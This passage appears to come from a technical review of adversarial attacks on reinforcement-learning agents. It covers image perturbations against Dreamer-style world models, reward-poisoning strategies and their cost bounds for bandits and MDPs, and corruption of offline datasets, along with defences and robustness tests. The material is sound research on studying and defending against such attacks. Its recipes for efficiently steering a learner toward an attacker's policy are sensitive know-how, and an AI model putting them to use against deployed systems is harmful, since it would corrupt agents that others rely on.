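| Hopper | 3,167 / 636 | 3,060 / 784 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
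| Walker2d | 4,472 / 1,086 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −872 | 5,696 / −513 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

With ordinary training, memory hardly helped. The LSTM's worst-case reward was slightly higher on three robots and lower on HalfCheetah. This makes sense, because an agent that never receives false observations in training has no reason to learn to check observations against each other. When agents were trained against an adversary, the LSTM did better on all four robots, with and without an attack, although the worst-case difference on HalfCheetah was small compared with the variation between runs.

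The penalty often mattered more than memory. On Ant, a feedforward agent trained with the penalty and no adversary earned 2,511 in the worst case, while the LSTM trained against an adversary without the penalty earned 716. Memory is of limited use if a tiny perturbation can still greatly change what the agent's network computes from each observation.

The LSTM's worst-case figures are also less certain than the others. The proof that reinforcement learning can find the strongest attack applies only to policies without memory. Against an LSTM, the strongest attack may depend on what is stored in the network's memory, which would make it harder to find.

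### How a false observation lingers

Suppose a stationary robot estimates its position as 0.9 times its previous estimate plus 0.1 times its latest reading. If one reading is wrong by a metre, the estimate is off by 10 cm at that step, 9 cm at the next, 8.1 cm at the one after, and so on. A robot that used only its latest reading would be off by a metre, but for just one step. The errors add up to one metre in both cases, since 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

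Spreading the error out usually helps against a single false reading, because a robot can often tolerate being 10 cm off. It helps less against a persistent attacker. If every reading is wrong by a metre, the estimate drifts until it is wrong by almost a metre too. After the attack ends, the robot needs 22 correct readings to bring the error below 10 cm.

In this example the error shrinks by a tenth at every step, but a trained recurrent network may shrink errors or enlarge them. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) compared the error in a recurrent network's internal state one step after a false input with the error that an equally large perturbation causes in a network without memory. The recurrent network's error was 2.26 times as large in one design and 0.65 times as large in another, whose internal state is partly random. Further training on attacked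 inputs reduced the first design's amplification by about 60%. These small demonstrations measure error in the internal state rather than the reward the agent loses, but they suggest that how much an error persists depends heavily on the type of network.

### Where a false image enters a Dreamer agent

A world model adds prediction to memory. Most of the attack research concerns Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from camera images. At each step, a Dreamer agent works as follows:

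1. An encoder compresses the image into a short list of numbers.
2. A recurrent network combines these numbers with the previous internal state and the last action to produce a new latent state, the agent's running summary of its situation. One part of the latent state carries memory, and a random part represents uncertainty.
3. The actor, which is the agent's policy, chooses an action from the latent state.

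Another network, the critic, estimates the value of each latent state. During training, the world model starts from a latent state and predicts a series of future states and rewards without any new images. The actor and critic learn from these predictions, called imagined rollouts, so a Dreamer agent can train on far more steps than it takes in its environment.

A false image enters through the encoder and distorts the latent state. The actor uses that state immediately, and the recurrent network carries part of the error into the next state. The world model then predicts from a false starting point, so its predictions would be wrong even if it had learned the environment's dynamics perfectly. If the agent's policy is frozen, the attack does not change what the model has learned.

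In principle, the world model could also expose the attack. Before each image arrives, the model predicts the random part of the latent state, then uses the image to revise that prediction. A large revision may mean that the image is false, but it can also mean that something unexpected happened in the environment, so a standard Dreamer agent accepts the revision in either case.

### Which part of the agent is weakest

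In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four versions of Dreamer on 20 simulated tasks. Ten were robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, such as closing a window, and ten were balancing, reaching and walking tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Without an attack, the agents succeeded in at least 97% of attempts at the robot-arm tasks and averaged between 859 and 943 points out of 1,000 on the others.

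Every attack perturbs the camera image, within the same limit per pixel. The five attacks differ in what the perturbation is calculated to do inside the agent:

- policy divergence: move the actor's action probabilities as far as possible from their normal values
- policy entropy: make the actor's choices more random
- value suppression: lower the critic's estimate of the current state
- latent drift: move the latent state away from its correct value
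- dynamics consistency: widen the gap between the latent state that the model predicted and the one it infers from the image

The table gives average performance over a range of perturbation sizes for two of the four agents. A score of 1 means full success on the robot-arm tasks or 1,000 points on the control tasks.

| Perturbation | R2-Dreamer, robot arm | Dreamer-InfoNCE, robot arm | R2-Dreamer, control | Dreamer-InfoNCE, control |
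|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.763 |
| Policy divergence | 0.587 | 0.519 | 0.351 | 0.319 |
| Policy entropy | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.381 | 0.304 |
| Value suppression | 0.497 | 0.427 | 0.350 | 0.313 |
| Latent drift | 0.597 | 0.571 | 0.391 | 0.354 |
| Dynamics consistency | 0.651 | 0.656 | 0.421 | 0.382 |

Attacking the value estimate did about as much harm as attacking the policy directly. Across the 80 combinations of agent and task, value suppression was the strongest attack in 32, one of the two policy attacks in 40, and latent drift and dynamics consistency in only four each. Attacks on the latent state and dynamics still did far more harm than random noise. The paper's abstract says they can be just as damaging as direct policy attacks, which is true in a few cases but not typical.

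Value suppression succeeds even though a trained Dreamer agent chooses its actions without using the critic. This is probably because the actor and critic both use the same latent state, so a perturbation that distorts it enough to cause errors in one will often cause errors in the other. Testing only attacks on the agent's action probabilities would miss the strongest attack in many tasks.

### Early, late and occasional attacks

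Zhang, Tan and colleagues also varied the timing of the attacks on four of the control tasks. The scores below are averages over the five attacks.

| Images attacked | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| First half of the run | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Second half of the run | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Every second image | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Every fourth image | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Every sixth image | 0.95 | 0.93 |

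Attacking the first half of a run did more harm than attacking the second half with the same number of false images. The researchers attribute this to memory, saying that early errors enter the latent state and affect decisions after the attack has stopped. That may be part of it, but a robot knocked over by an early attack also has more time to lose reward, with or without memory. The benchmark includes no agent without memory, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

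The results for occasional attacks suggest that the latent state recovers quickly. When three true images followed each false one, the agent performed about as well as it did under random noise. If errors stayed in memory for long, the damage should have built up over the run.

Filtering the images gave limited protection. Compressing them as JPEGs, or replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, recovered some of the lost performance when the attacker ignored the filter, but less when the attacker took it into account. Adding random noise lost less of its benefit against attackers who adapted to it, but only because that benefit was small to begin with, and it sometimes made performance worse. Filters worked best on a task in which a robot arm slides a plate, where the large shapes remain recognisable after blurring. They worked worst on balancing a pole, perhaps because blurring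 also removes the thin pole the agent has to follow.

All of these attacks except the random noise assume a white-box attacker, who can read even the latent state at every step. On one reaching task, perturbations computed on one Dreamer agent also seriously harmed the others, which makes the need for full access to the target slightly less strict. But the four agents share most of their design and had the same training budget, so an attacker with such a close copy would already know a great deal about the target. All the tasks are also simulated. On a physical robot, an attacker would have to insert each perturbation into the camera feed in real time, or produce it through lighting or objects in the scene.

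### A stronger search finds weaker agents

*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates the search over five types of attack and over settings such as the size of the perturbation and the number of steps used to calculate it. The search starts with settings that worked against agents with similar internal representations, and a small language model then proposes changes based on the results of each trial.

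On 20 control tasks, the attacks WMAttack found reduced the score of DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer, by an average of 68%. Attacks found by random search reduced it by 35%, and those found by a system adapted from Claudini, an earlier automated attack search for language models, reduced it by 32%. On the harder of two reaching tasks, WMAttack found a loss of 86%, while the other two searches found losses of only 6% and 9%, which would have made the agent look robust.

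The average loss across 26 Atari games is 103%, against 50% for the Claudini-style search, but Private Eye inflates the result. Scores in that game can become negative, and the agent lost more than seven times its normal score there. Without Private Eye, the averages are about 79% and 42%.

The program can also choose larger perturbations. In 14 of the 26 games, its best attack had a limit of at least 20 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel, while a single step was enough to ruin a DQN agent's game of Pong. In the control tasks, the limit was always 10 steps. The search took about twice as long as competing methods on those tasks, so some of its advantage may come from extra computing time.

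Guo and colleagues also tested designs outside the Dreamer family. TD-MPC2, which uses its world model to plan while it acts, lost 62% of its score on ten control tasks. IRIS, which predicts the future with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, lost 55% on ten Atari games. The weakness is therefore not specific to Dreamer. But neither WMAttack nor ARB4WM ran the same attacks on comparable agents without a world model, so we can't tell from their results whether a world model makes an agent more or less vulnerable overall.

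### Using prediction to reject false observations

A designer can use the gap between prediction and observation as a defence. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) describes agents that reject sensor inputs when this gap, measured as surprise, is too large. It gives one method for agents with several sensors and another for a single faulty sensor. In simulated driving, this approach preserved performance better than the baselines under various types and levels of noise, and it made two very different world models, DreamerV3 and Cosmos, more stable.

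Those tests used noise, which doesn't adapt to the defence. An attacker who knew about the check could look for perturbations that mislead the actor while keeping the surprise low, or could change the observations gradually so that each one matched the prediction made from the one before. It is also hard to choose the level of surprise at which the agent should reject an observation. If the threshold is too low, the agent will ignore a pedestrian who steps into the road unexpectedly, and if it is too high, the agent will accept most false images.

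## When can altered rewards make an agent learn the attacker's policy?

An attacker can teach an agent the attacker's policy while altering few rewards if it can make that policy look best by changing only the rewards for other actions. It then alters rewards only when the agent departs from the policy, which a good learner soon stops doing. The attacker must also be able to change each reward by enough to make the other actions look worse.

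At each step, the attacker replaces the agent's reward r with r + δ to make the agent follow a target policy. Researchers usually measure an attack by the total size of these changes, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + …. They call it efficient if the agent follows the target policy in almost every step while the average size of the changes per step shrinks towards zero.

### Why good learners are cheap to mislead

The simplest setting is a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses from the same actions and no choice affects the next situation. Suppose action A gives an average reward of 0.8 and action B gives 0.4, and the agent estimates the value of each action separately. The attacker wants the agent to choose B.

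Whenever the agent tries A, the attacker lowers the reward by 0.5, from 0.8 to 0.3. The agent then estimates that B is better and returns to A only occasionally, to check. If it tries A 100 times in 10,000 rounds, the attacker changes the rewards by a total of 50. The agent loses 0.4 of real reward in each of the other 9,900 rounds, for a total of 3,960.

Raising B's reward to 0.9 would have the same effect on the agent's choices, but the attacker would have to add 0.5 in each of those 9,900 rounds, for a total of 4,950. An efficient attacker therefore leaves the target action's reward unchanged and makes the alternatives look worse.

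Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with always choosing the best action. A "no-regret" learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so it must choose actions that look worse less and less often. With many good bandit algorithms, the number of these choices grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If the agent in the example tries A 100 times in 10,000 rounds, it would try A about 200 times in 100 million rounds, and the attacker would still need to alter rewards by a total of only 100. An agent that chose at random in a tenth of all rounds would try A in 5% of them, so the total change needed to mislead it would be 250 over 10,000 rounds and 2.5 million over 100 million. But this agent would also keep losing reward when nobody attacked.

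In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) designed attacks of this kind against two popular algorithms and proved that the total change to the rewards grows only logarithmically over time. Their attacker does not know the true average rewards. It estimates them from the rewards it sees, and lowers the rewards of the alternatives slightly more than the estimates require, to allow for error. They give the example of a news site that learns from clicks which articles to show, where an attacker could keep an important article from certain readers. In large systems like this, one component often selects the action, another matches it with the reward, and a third updates the policy, so an attacker could alter the reward as it passes between them.

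Later work further reduced the total change an attacker must make to the rewards. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) presents an attack on UCB, an algorithm that gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. The total change this attack needs grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the paper proves that no attack could succeed with much less.

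Learners designed for unpredictable rewards are no safer. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can efficiently mislead any no-regret algorithm for bandits whose rewards may follow no fixed pattern. Such an algorithm guarantees good performance on the rewards it receives, and the attacker's target action is the best one under those altered rewards. Some algorithms are proven to tolerate corrupted rewards, but many of these proofs assume that the attacker must alter the rewards before the agent chooses. An attacker who sees the choice first is harder to resist, because it needs to alter only the reward for the action the agent took.

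### When actions share an estimate

The attack on A and B works because the agent estimates each action's reward separately, so lowering A's reward leaves its estimate of B unchanged. Many agents instead describe each action by a list of numbers, called features, and learn a weight for each feature. Suppose the agent uses one feature, equal to 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and estimates an action's reward by multiplying the feature by its weight. The correct weight is 0.8, which gives 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B.

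If the attacker leaves B's reward at 0.4, the agent's experience with B implies a weight of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and A still looks better. B looks better only if the weight is negative. If the agent fits the weight by least squares over 10,000 rounds, including 100 trials of A, the attacker must remove more than 2,060 of reward in total to make the weight negative. This holds even if the attacker changes only A's rewards, where changes have the most effect. That total is about 41 times what is needed against an agent that estimates each action's reward separately, and it grows in proportion to the number of rounds because each genuine reward for B pulls the weight back up.

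Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, discovered this kind of protection and worked out exactly when it holds. In one of their examples, the true weights of two features are 1 and 1, and there are three actions:

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1 |

The attacker wants the agent to choose action 1. If the attacker leaves that action's reward at 1, the second weight must also be 1. The estimates for actions 2 and 3 then add up to 4 whatever the first weight is, so at least one of those actions has an estimate of 2 or more and looks better than action 1. Therefore, no efficient attack exists against LinUCB, a standard algorithm for such problems, even though it has no special defences. Without action 3, the attacker could push the first weight down to −2, which would make action 2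 look worthless.

This protection applies only to a particular target. In the same example, false rewards that match weights of −1 and 0 leave action 3's reward at 1 but make the other two actions appear to give rewards of 0 and −1. The attacker therefore needs little tampering to teach the agent to choose action 3, and the agent loses as much real reward as it would have lost with action 1.

If the agent estimates every action separately, an efficient attack exists for every target. Shared features only sometimes prevent one. In simulations with 30 actions and 10 features, Wang and colleagues efficiently misled both LinUCB and an algorithm designed to tolerate corrupted rewards, although the second required larger total changes to the rewards. They had selected environments where their theory predicted success, so the results don't show how common such environments are.

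An attacker who does not know the true weights must first use false rewards that make the target action look best, so that the agent tries it often and reveals the action's true reward. The attacker then switches to a different set of false rewards. The switch is a weak point because the agent could look for a sudden change in its rewards.

### How large a false reward must be

In most tasks an action also affects what happens next, so the attacker has to change long-term values. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) calculated what an attacker can do to a Q-learning agent while changing each reward by at most Δ.

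In one example, an agent moves along a row of five states. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward, reaching the goal at the right-hand end adds 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The best policy is always to move right, but the attacker wants the agent to move left in the leftmost state, where it just hits a wall. Under the true rewards, moving left there is worth about 0.1385 less than moving right.

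An extra reward of Δ at every step raises a Q value by Δ + 0.9Δ + 0.81Δ + … = 10Δ. An attacker can therefore eventually raise one action's value by at most 10Δ and lower another's by at most 10Δ, closing a gap of at most 20Δ. If Δ is below 0.1385/20, or about 0.0069, the attack must fail in the long run, however many rewards the attacker alters.

The attack is also certain to be possible when Δ is large enough. If the attacker raises the value of the target action by x and lowers the value of the alternative by x, the gap closes when x is just over 0.069. The reward that produces a given Q value depends on that value and on γ times the value of the next state, so with γ = 0.9 the attacker may need to change a reward by as much as x + 0.9x = 1.9x. A Δ of just over 0.132 is therefore enough.

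In general, for a target whose largest disadvantage in any state is G, the two limits are:

- attack impossible: Δ < (1 − γ)G/2
- attack possible: Δ > (1 + γ)G/2

The upper limit is 19 times the lower one when γ is 0.9, and 199 times when γ is 0.99. Neither formula determines whether an attack between the two limits will succeed. In the five-state world, attacks with a limit of 0.1 succeeded, so an attacker does not always need to reach the upper limit. Only the lower limit therefore gives a designer a guarantee.

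Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action is much better than the others. This raises the lower limit, but it helps only if the limit on the attacker's changes stays the same. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten and the attacker can then make changes ten times as large, the agent is no safer.

A limit on the reported reward can also block an attack. Suppose every reward must lie between 0 and 1, and an agent makes two choices per run. It first goes left or right, and either choice gives a reward of 0.5. Left leads to a poor room 90% of the time and a rich room 10% of the time, and right reverses these probabilities. The target policy is to go left and then take an action that yields 0.1 in the poor room and 0.9 in the rich one.

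Following the target policy earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.68. Even if the attacker lowers the reward for going right to 0, going right still earns more, at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the attacker also lowered the 0.9 in the rich room, it would have to alter rewards in a tenth of all runs even when the agent follows the target policy, because the agent still collects that reward in those runs. But if the attacker could report a reward of −0.2 for going right, the total for going right would fall to 0.62, below the target policy's 0.68, and the attack would succeed.

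*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker who alters only rewards, and leaves those of the target actions unchanged, cannot always make an agent learn the attacker's policy if rewards must stay within a fixed range. If rewards are unbounded, altering them is enough to teach any policy, and the total alteration grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs.

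An attacker who can also replace the agent's actions can succeed even when altered rewards must stay within the normal range. Whenever the agent chooses a different action from the target, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The agent cannot discover that its own choice would have led to a better outcome. Rejecting rewards outside the normal range is useful, but the channel that carries the agent's actions also needs protection.

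### Attackers who follow the agent's learning

The time an attack takes depends on whether the attacker can see what the agent has learned. A non-adaptive attacker chooses each false reward based on the current state, the action and the next state, while an adaptive attacker also uses the agent's current Q values. Zhang, Ma and colleagues measured this time by counting the steps on which the agent's Q values did not favour the target policy, including any after they first did.

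A non-adaptive attacker has to wait for the agent to reach the states where it should learn the target actions. If the agent explores at random, this may take a very long time, and the guaranteed upper bound on the attack time grows exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attacker can use false rewards to lead the agent to those states. It starts with the target state farthest from the agent's starting point, teaches the target action there, and moves on to the next state without undoing what the agent has learned. For grid worlds with few target states, the time this takes grows only polynomially.

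In the five-state world, the non-adaptive attack with a limit of 0.2 left the agent with a policy other than the attacker's target for an average of 9,430 out of 100,000 steps. An adaptive attack with a limit of 1 reduced this to 30.4 steps, and an improved version trained by reinforcement learning reduced it to 13. Part of the difference comes from the larger limit. But when both kinds of attack had the same limit of 2, in worlds of three to 12 states, the non-adaptive attack time still grew roughly exponentially with the number of states, while the adaptive time grew only linearly.

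With a limit of 0.1, the adaptive attacks were no better than the non-adaptive ones. Seeing the agent's Q values helps an attacker only if it can also change the rewards enough to use that information, so a tight limit on rewards may slow down even a well-informed attacker.

Hiding how the agent and its environment work offers less protection. The attack in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) needs no prior knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm. It assumes only that the agent is a no-regret learner, and it provably performs nearly as well as the best attack with full knowledge. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Xu and Singh led agents with neural-network policies to learn various target policies on a limited budget, also without knowing the algorithm or how the environment worked.

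### A test for linear MDPs

Shared features can also protect an agent in tasks with many steps. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for this in linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, a list of d features, φ(s,a), describes each state-action pair. The expected reward is φ(s,a)·θ, where θ is a list of weights, and the probabilities of the next states are also linear in the features. The features can be complicated functions of the state, such as the outputs of a neural network. An ordinary table of states and actions is the special case in which each pair has its own feature.

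The test looks for false reward weights, θ†, that make the target policy best by the widest possible margin, ε. It is a convex quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve efficiently when there are finitely many states and actions. The program maximises ε under three constraints:

- In every state that the target policy reaches, the target action's Q value under the false rewards exceeds that of every other action by at least ε.
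- In those states, the false reward for the target action equals the true one, so φ·θ† = φ·θ.
- The length of θ† is at most √d, which keeps the false rewards on a normal scale.

The first constraint compares Q values, so it accounts for later rewards as well as immediate ones. The second requires the attacker to leave the reward unchanged whenever the agent does what the attacker wants.

ε* is the largest achievable margin. In the example with A and B, the shared feature forces θ† to be 0.8, so ε* = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and the attack fails. With separate estimates, the attacker can set A's weight to 0.3 and leave B's at 0.4, so ε* is at least 0.1. The two-step counterexample from Rangi and colleagues also fails the test, with ε* = −0.1.

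If ε* is above 0, the attacker reports rewards based on θ† whenever the agent departs from the target policy. Each run in which it does so adds at least ε* to the agent's regret, as measured by the false rewards. If the agent's total regret is R, it can therefore depart from the target policy in at most R/ε* runs. If R is 1,000 after a million runs and ε* = 0.1, the agent departs in at most 10,000 runs, or 1%. With ε* = 0.001, the bound is all million runs, so it guarantees nothing yet. For any no-regret learner, however, R grows more slowly than the number of runs, so the share of runs in which the agent departs and the attacker alters rewards eventually shrinks towards zero.

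If ε* is 0 or less, no efficient attack works against every no-regret learner. The proof uses LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that estimates linear Q values and favours actions it has rarely tried. If an efficient attack succeeded against it, the agent would follow the target policy in almost every run, and the genuine rewards from those runs would outweigh the false ones in its estimates for the target actions. Because the agent also prefers those actions, its estimates would solve the program with a margin of at least 0, which is impossible if ε* is negative. A separate argument covers ε* = 0.

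"Robust" here therefore means only that at least one ordinary learner can resist every efficient attack towards this target. Another learner in the same environment might not. An attacker with an unlimited budget could still succeed. The proof also uses a version of LSVI-UCB that regularizes its weights more strongly than the original, and increasingly so over time.

### How well the test predicts attacks

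Few realistic tasks are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues trained neural networks to represent simulated tasks with features that make rewards and transitions approximately linear. They then calculated ε* for each representation and attacked agents that used it.

In Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot is meant to run forwards, but the attacker wanted it to run backwards. In MountainCar, the attacker wanted the car to climb the hill opposite the one it is meant to climb. In Pendulum, the attacker wanted the agent to hold the pole horizontally instead of balancing it upright.

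For each task, the researchers gathered 100 descriptions that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust, and did up to 20,000 training runs on each. They checked whether the attacker changed the rewards less over time and whether the agent ended up behaving as the attacker wanted. The table shows how often each result matched the prediction.

| Task | Predicted vulnerable: spending slowed | Predicted vulnerable: agent adopted target behaviour | Predicted robust: spending did not slow | Predicted robust: agent did not adopt target behaviour |
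|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

Attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the cases predicted to be vulnerable and in 5% to 12% of those predicted to be robust. Wrongly predicting that a case is robust is the worse error for a designer. In MountainCar, 12% of the supposedly robust cases ended with the agent behaving as the attacker wanted.

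The behavioural check is fairly crude. A car counts as having adopted the target behaviour if its average position is on the attacker's side of the start, even if it never climbs the hill. A second check measures how much the attacker changes the rewards. It fits a straight line to the early part of the attack and checks whether later changes fall below that line. This cannot prove how the amount of change would grow in a longer attack.

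Half-Cheetah produced both vulnerable and robust sets of features, because the networks' training involves chance and the researchers stopped it early. The task itself therefore can't be classed as robust or vulnerable, since the result depends on the features an agent uses. An agent that keeps changing its features as it learns could move from one class to the other. The researchers kept training networks until they had enough examples of each class, so the equal numbers don't show how common robustness is.

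Errors in the learned features matter most when ε* is close to 0. In a separate experiment with artificial linear MDPs, the researchers added random errors to the reward weights. At the highest error level, the test was still correct in at least 98% of clear cases, but in only 60% of cases with ε* between −0.1 and 0.1. Even small errors in the features often changed the sign of ε*, so a slightly negative result from learned features is unreliable.

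The test also considers only one target policy at a time. An attacker who can't easily train a car to climb the wrong hill might still be able to train it to stand still. The program can handle a group of similar policies if they all reach the same states, but otherwise a designer has to test each harmful policy separately. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also caution that a prediction that is correct for the learned linear description may not hold in the original environment, which is often nonlinear.

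## Does it matter how the agent learns and where its rewards come from?

Both matter. False rewards can ruin an agent that learns online, by acting, because they also change what it tries next and therefore what experience it gathers. The same rewards can do little to an agent that learns offline, from recordings, because many such agents stay close to the recorded behavior whatever the rewards are. They do nothing to an agent that learns by imitation, because it copies demonstrations and uses no rewards. The source of the rewards determines who can falsify them. For some language models, that includes any user who can rate an answer.

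### How exploration carries a false reward

Suppose a robot tries a good action and receives a large false penalty. Its network lowers the value estimate for that action, and usually for similar actions in similar states. The robot then tries the action less often, so it collects few of the true rewards that would correct the estimate. The error also spreads to the estimates for earlier states, and the robot stops heading for places where the action would be rewarded.

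In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) used this effect to attack agents without knowing their learning algorithm or how their environment worked. Their attacker picks a policy at random and lowers the reward whenever the agent does roughly what that policy would do. The agent learns to avoid those actions, including some that it needs. In a maze with ten crossroads, where only one of the four directions at each leads to the exit, the random policy picks a wrong direction at all ten with a probability of 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. In the other 94% of cases, the agent learns to avoid at least one turn it has to take.

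In an open room, the agent could walk around the forbidden moves. A second attack therefore penalises every action except the one the random policy picks, so the agent learns to wander.

The table shows what the first attack did to Hopper, the one-legged simulated robot, over 600,000 training steps. TD3 and SAC are two common learning algorithms. "Random timing" is a baseline that changes rewards by the same amount at random moments. Each score is the agent's best during training, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, TD3 scored 3,502 and SAC scored 3,496.

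| Limit on altered steps | TD3, random timing | TD3, chosen actions | SAC, random timing | SAC, chosen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,468 | 3,463 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,414 | 3,335 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 3,355 | 2,220 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 3,492 | 55 |

An attack that altered at most 6,000 rewards kept the TD3 agent from ever learning to hop. Altering the same number of rewards at random moments made almost no difference. If all runs last equally long, random changes shift every policy's total reward by the same amount on average, so the best policy stays the best. Flipping the sign of the reward until the 1% budget ran out was also a weak attack, and left TD3 with a score of 3,157.

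The attacks failed in a few cases, such as a moon-landing game learned with a variant of DQN, perhaps because that agent did not settle quickly on the actions that looked best. They were also easy to notice. Each change to Hopper's reward was 25, while a very good policy earns about 4 per step, so a simple check on the size of rewards could have caught them.

### Why offline learners can succeed with the wrong rewards

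An offline learner cannot try an action to find out what it does. If its network overestimates an action that is missing from the data, no experience will correct the error. Designers therefore make offline algorithms pessimistic, meaning that they assign low values to actions and states that are rare or missing in the data. One simple method subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from an action's value, where n is the number of times the data records that action in that state. The penalty for an action recorded 100 times is a tenth of the penalty for one recorded once.

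Pessimism gives the agent a goal of staying within its recorded data, whatever the rewards are. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a survival instinct. Suppose a false reward is −3 at every step and γ = 0.99. Staying within the data forever is worth −3/(1 − 0.99) = −300. But ATAC, one of the algorithms they tested, allows value estimates to fall to twice that, or −600, so leaving the data can look even worse. If the recordings of a walking robot stop when it falls, the robot has to keep walking to stay within the data.

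Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on data whose rewards they had replaced with zeros, random numbers from 0 to 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. The table shows ATAC's results on six datasets of simulated robots, scored so that random behaviour gets 0 and an expert gets 100. "Medium" data come from a half-trained policy, and "replay" data come from the many policies an agent went through during training. "Copying" means imitating the recorded actions without using rewards.

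| Dataset | Copying | True rewards | All zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random actions | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

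On the medium Hopper data, all three sets of wrong rewards gave better results than the true ones. The effect also appeared on robot-arm tasks. An agent trained by copying inserted a peg in 58% of attempts, while agents trained with ATAC succeeded in 82% with the true rewards and 92% with negated ones.

### What the data must be like

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent can learn a nearly optimal policy from wrong rewards if the data have a "positive bias" and include the states and actions that the best policy would use. Positive bias means that, among policies that stay within the data, those that look best under the wrong rewards are also good under the true rewards.

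One source of positive bias is length. Hopper recordings end when the robot falls, so the longest ones are usually the best. Recordings from an expert are biased in another way, because any policy that keeps to the actions they contain behaves much like the expert.

Neither bias exists in the mixed HalfCheetah data. Every run, good or bad, lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent can stay within the data by copying a poor run. The Hopper replay data also contain many ways to survive, and the agent needs correct rewards to tell them apart. Negating the rewards halved the agent's score on the Hopper replay data.

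How the data record the end of a run also matters. In the tests with wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the final step of each fall from the Hopper and Walker2d data. If they had kept it, falling would have counted as a familiar event and the agent could have "survived" by falling. In the robot-arm tasks, they marked success as an ending that lasts forever. Without that mark, all runs, successful or failed, would have been 500 steps long, and the data would generally have had no bias towards success.

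The effect of false rewards also depends on the algorithm. On the medium Walker2d data, the score of CQL, another widely used offline method, fell from 81.4 with true rewards to 2.0 with zero rewards and 1.2 with random rewards. The decision transformer, which predicts actions from past behaviour and a desired total reward, scored between 75.5 and 76.6 with all four sets of rewards. It does not explicitly maximise reward, so false rewards have little effect on it.

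These results are probably somewhat optimistic. For most algorithms, the researchers tried up to four settings for each dataset and each kind of reward, and kept the one with the best true score. A company that trained on poisoned data might not have a true score to choose by.

Replacing rewards with zeros or negating them is also a crude attack. An attacker who can write any reward could favour a particular policy among those the data support, and diverse data give the attacker more policies to choose from. Designers usually want diverse data because they raise the best score an agent can reach, but such data may also make the rewards more worth attacking. Li and colleagues warn that relabelling the data with correct rewards may not fix the agent if staying within the data means behaving badly.

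### Corrupted observations and dynamics often do more harm

An offline dataset also records observations, actions and the states that followed. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) corrupted each of these in turn. They added random noise to 30% of the records, trained agents on the result and tested them in a clean environment. Corrupting the "dynamics" means falsifying the recorded next state, so the agent learns the wrong consequences of its actions.

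The table averages each method's scores over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, with replay data. EDAC and CQL are pessimistic methods. IQL is closer to imitation, and RIQL is the researchers' more robust version of IQL.

| Corrupted part of the record | Copying | EDAC | CQL | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 21.5 | 1.0 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| Actions | 25.7 | 77.1 | 50.8 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
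| Rewards | 23.8 | 15.2 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 70.5 |
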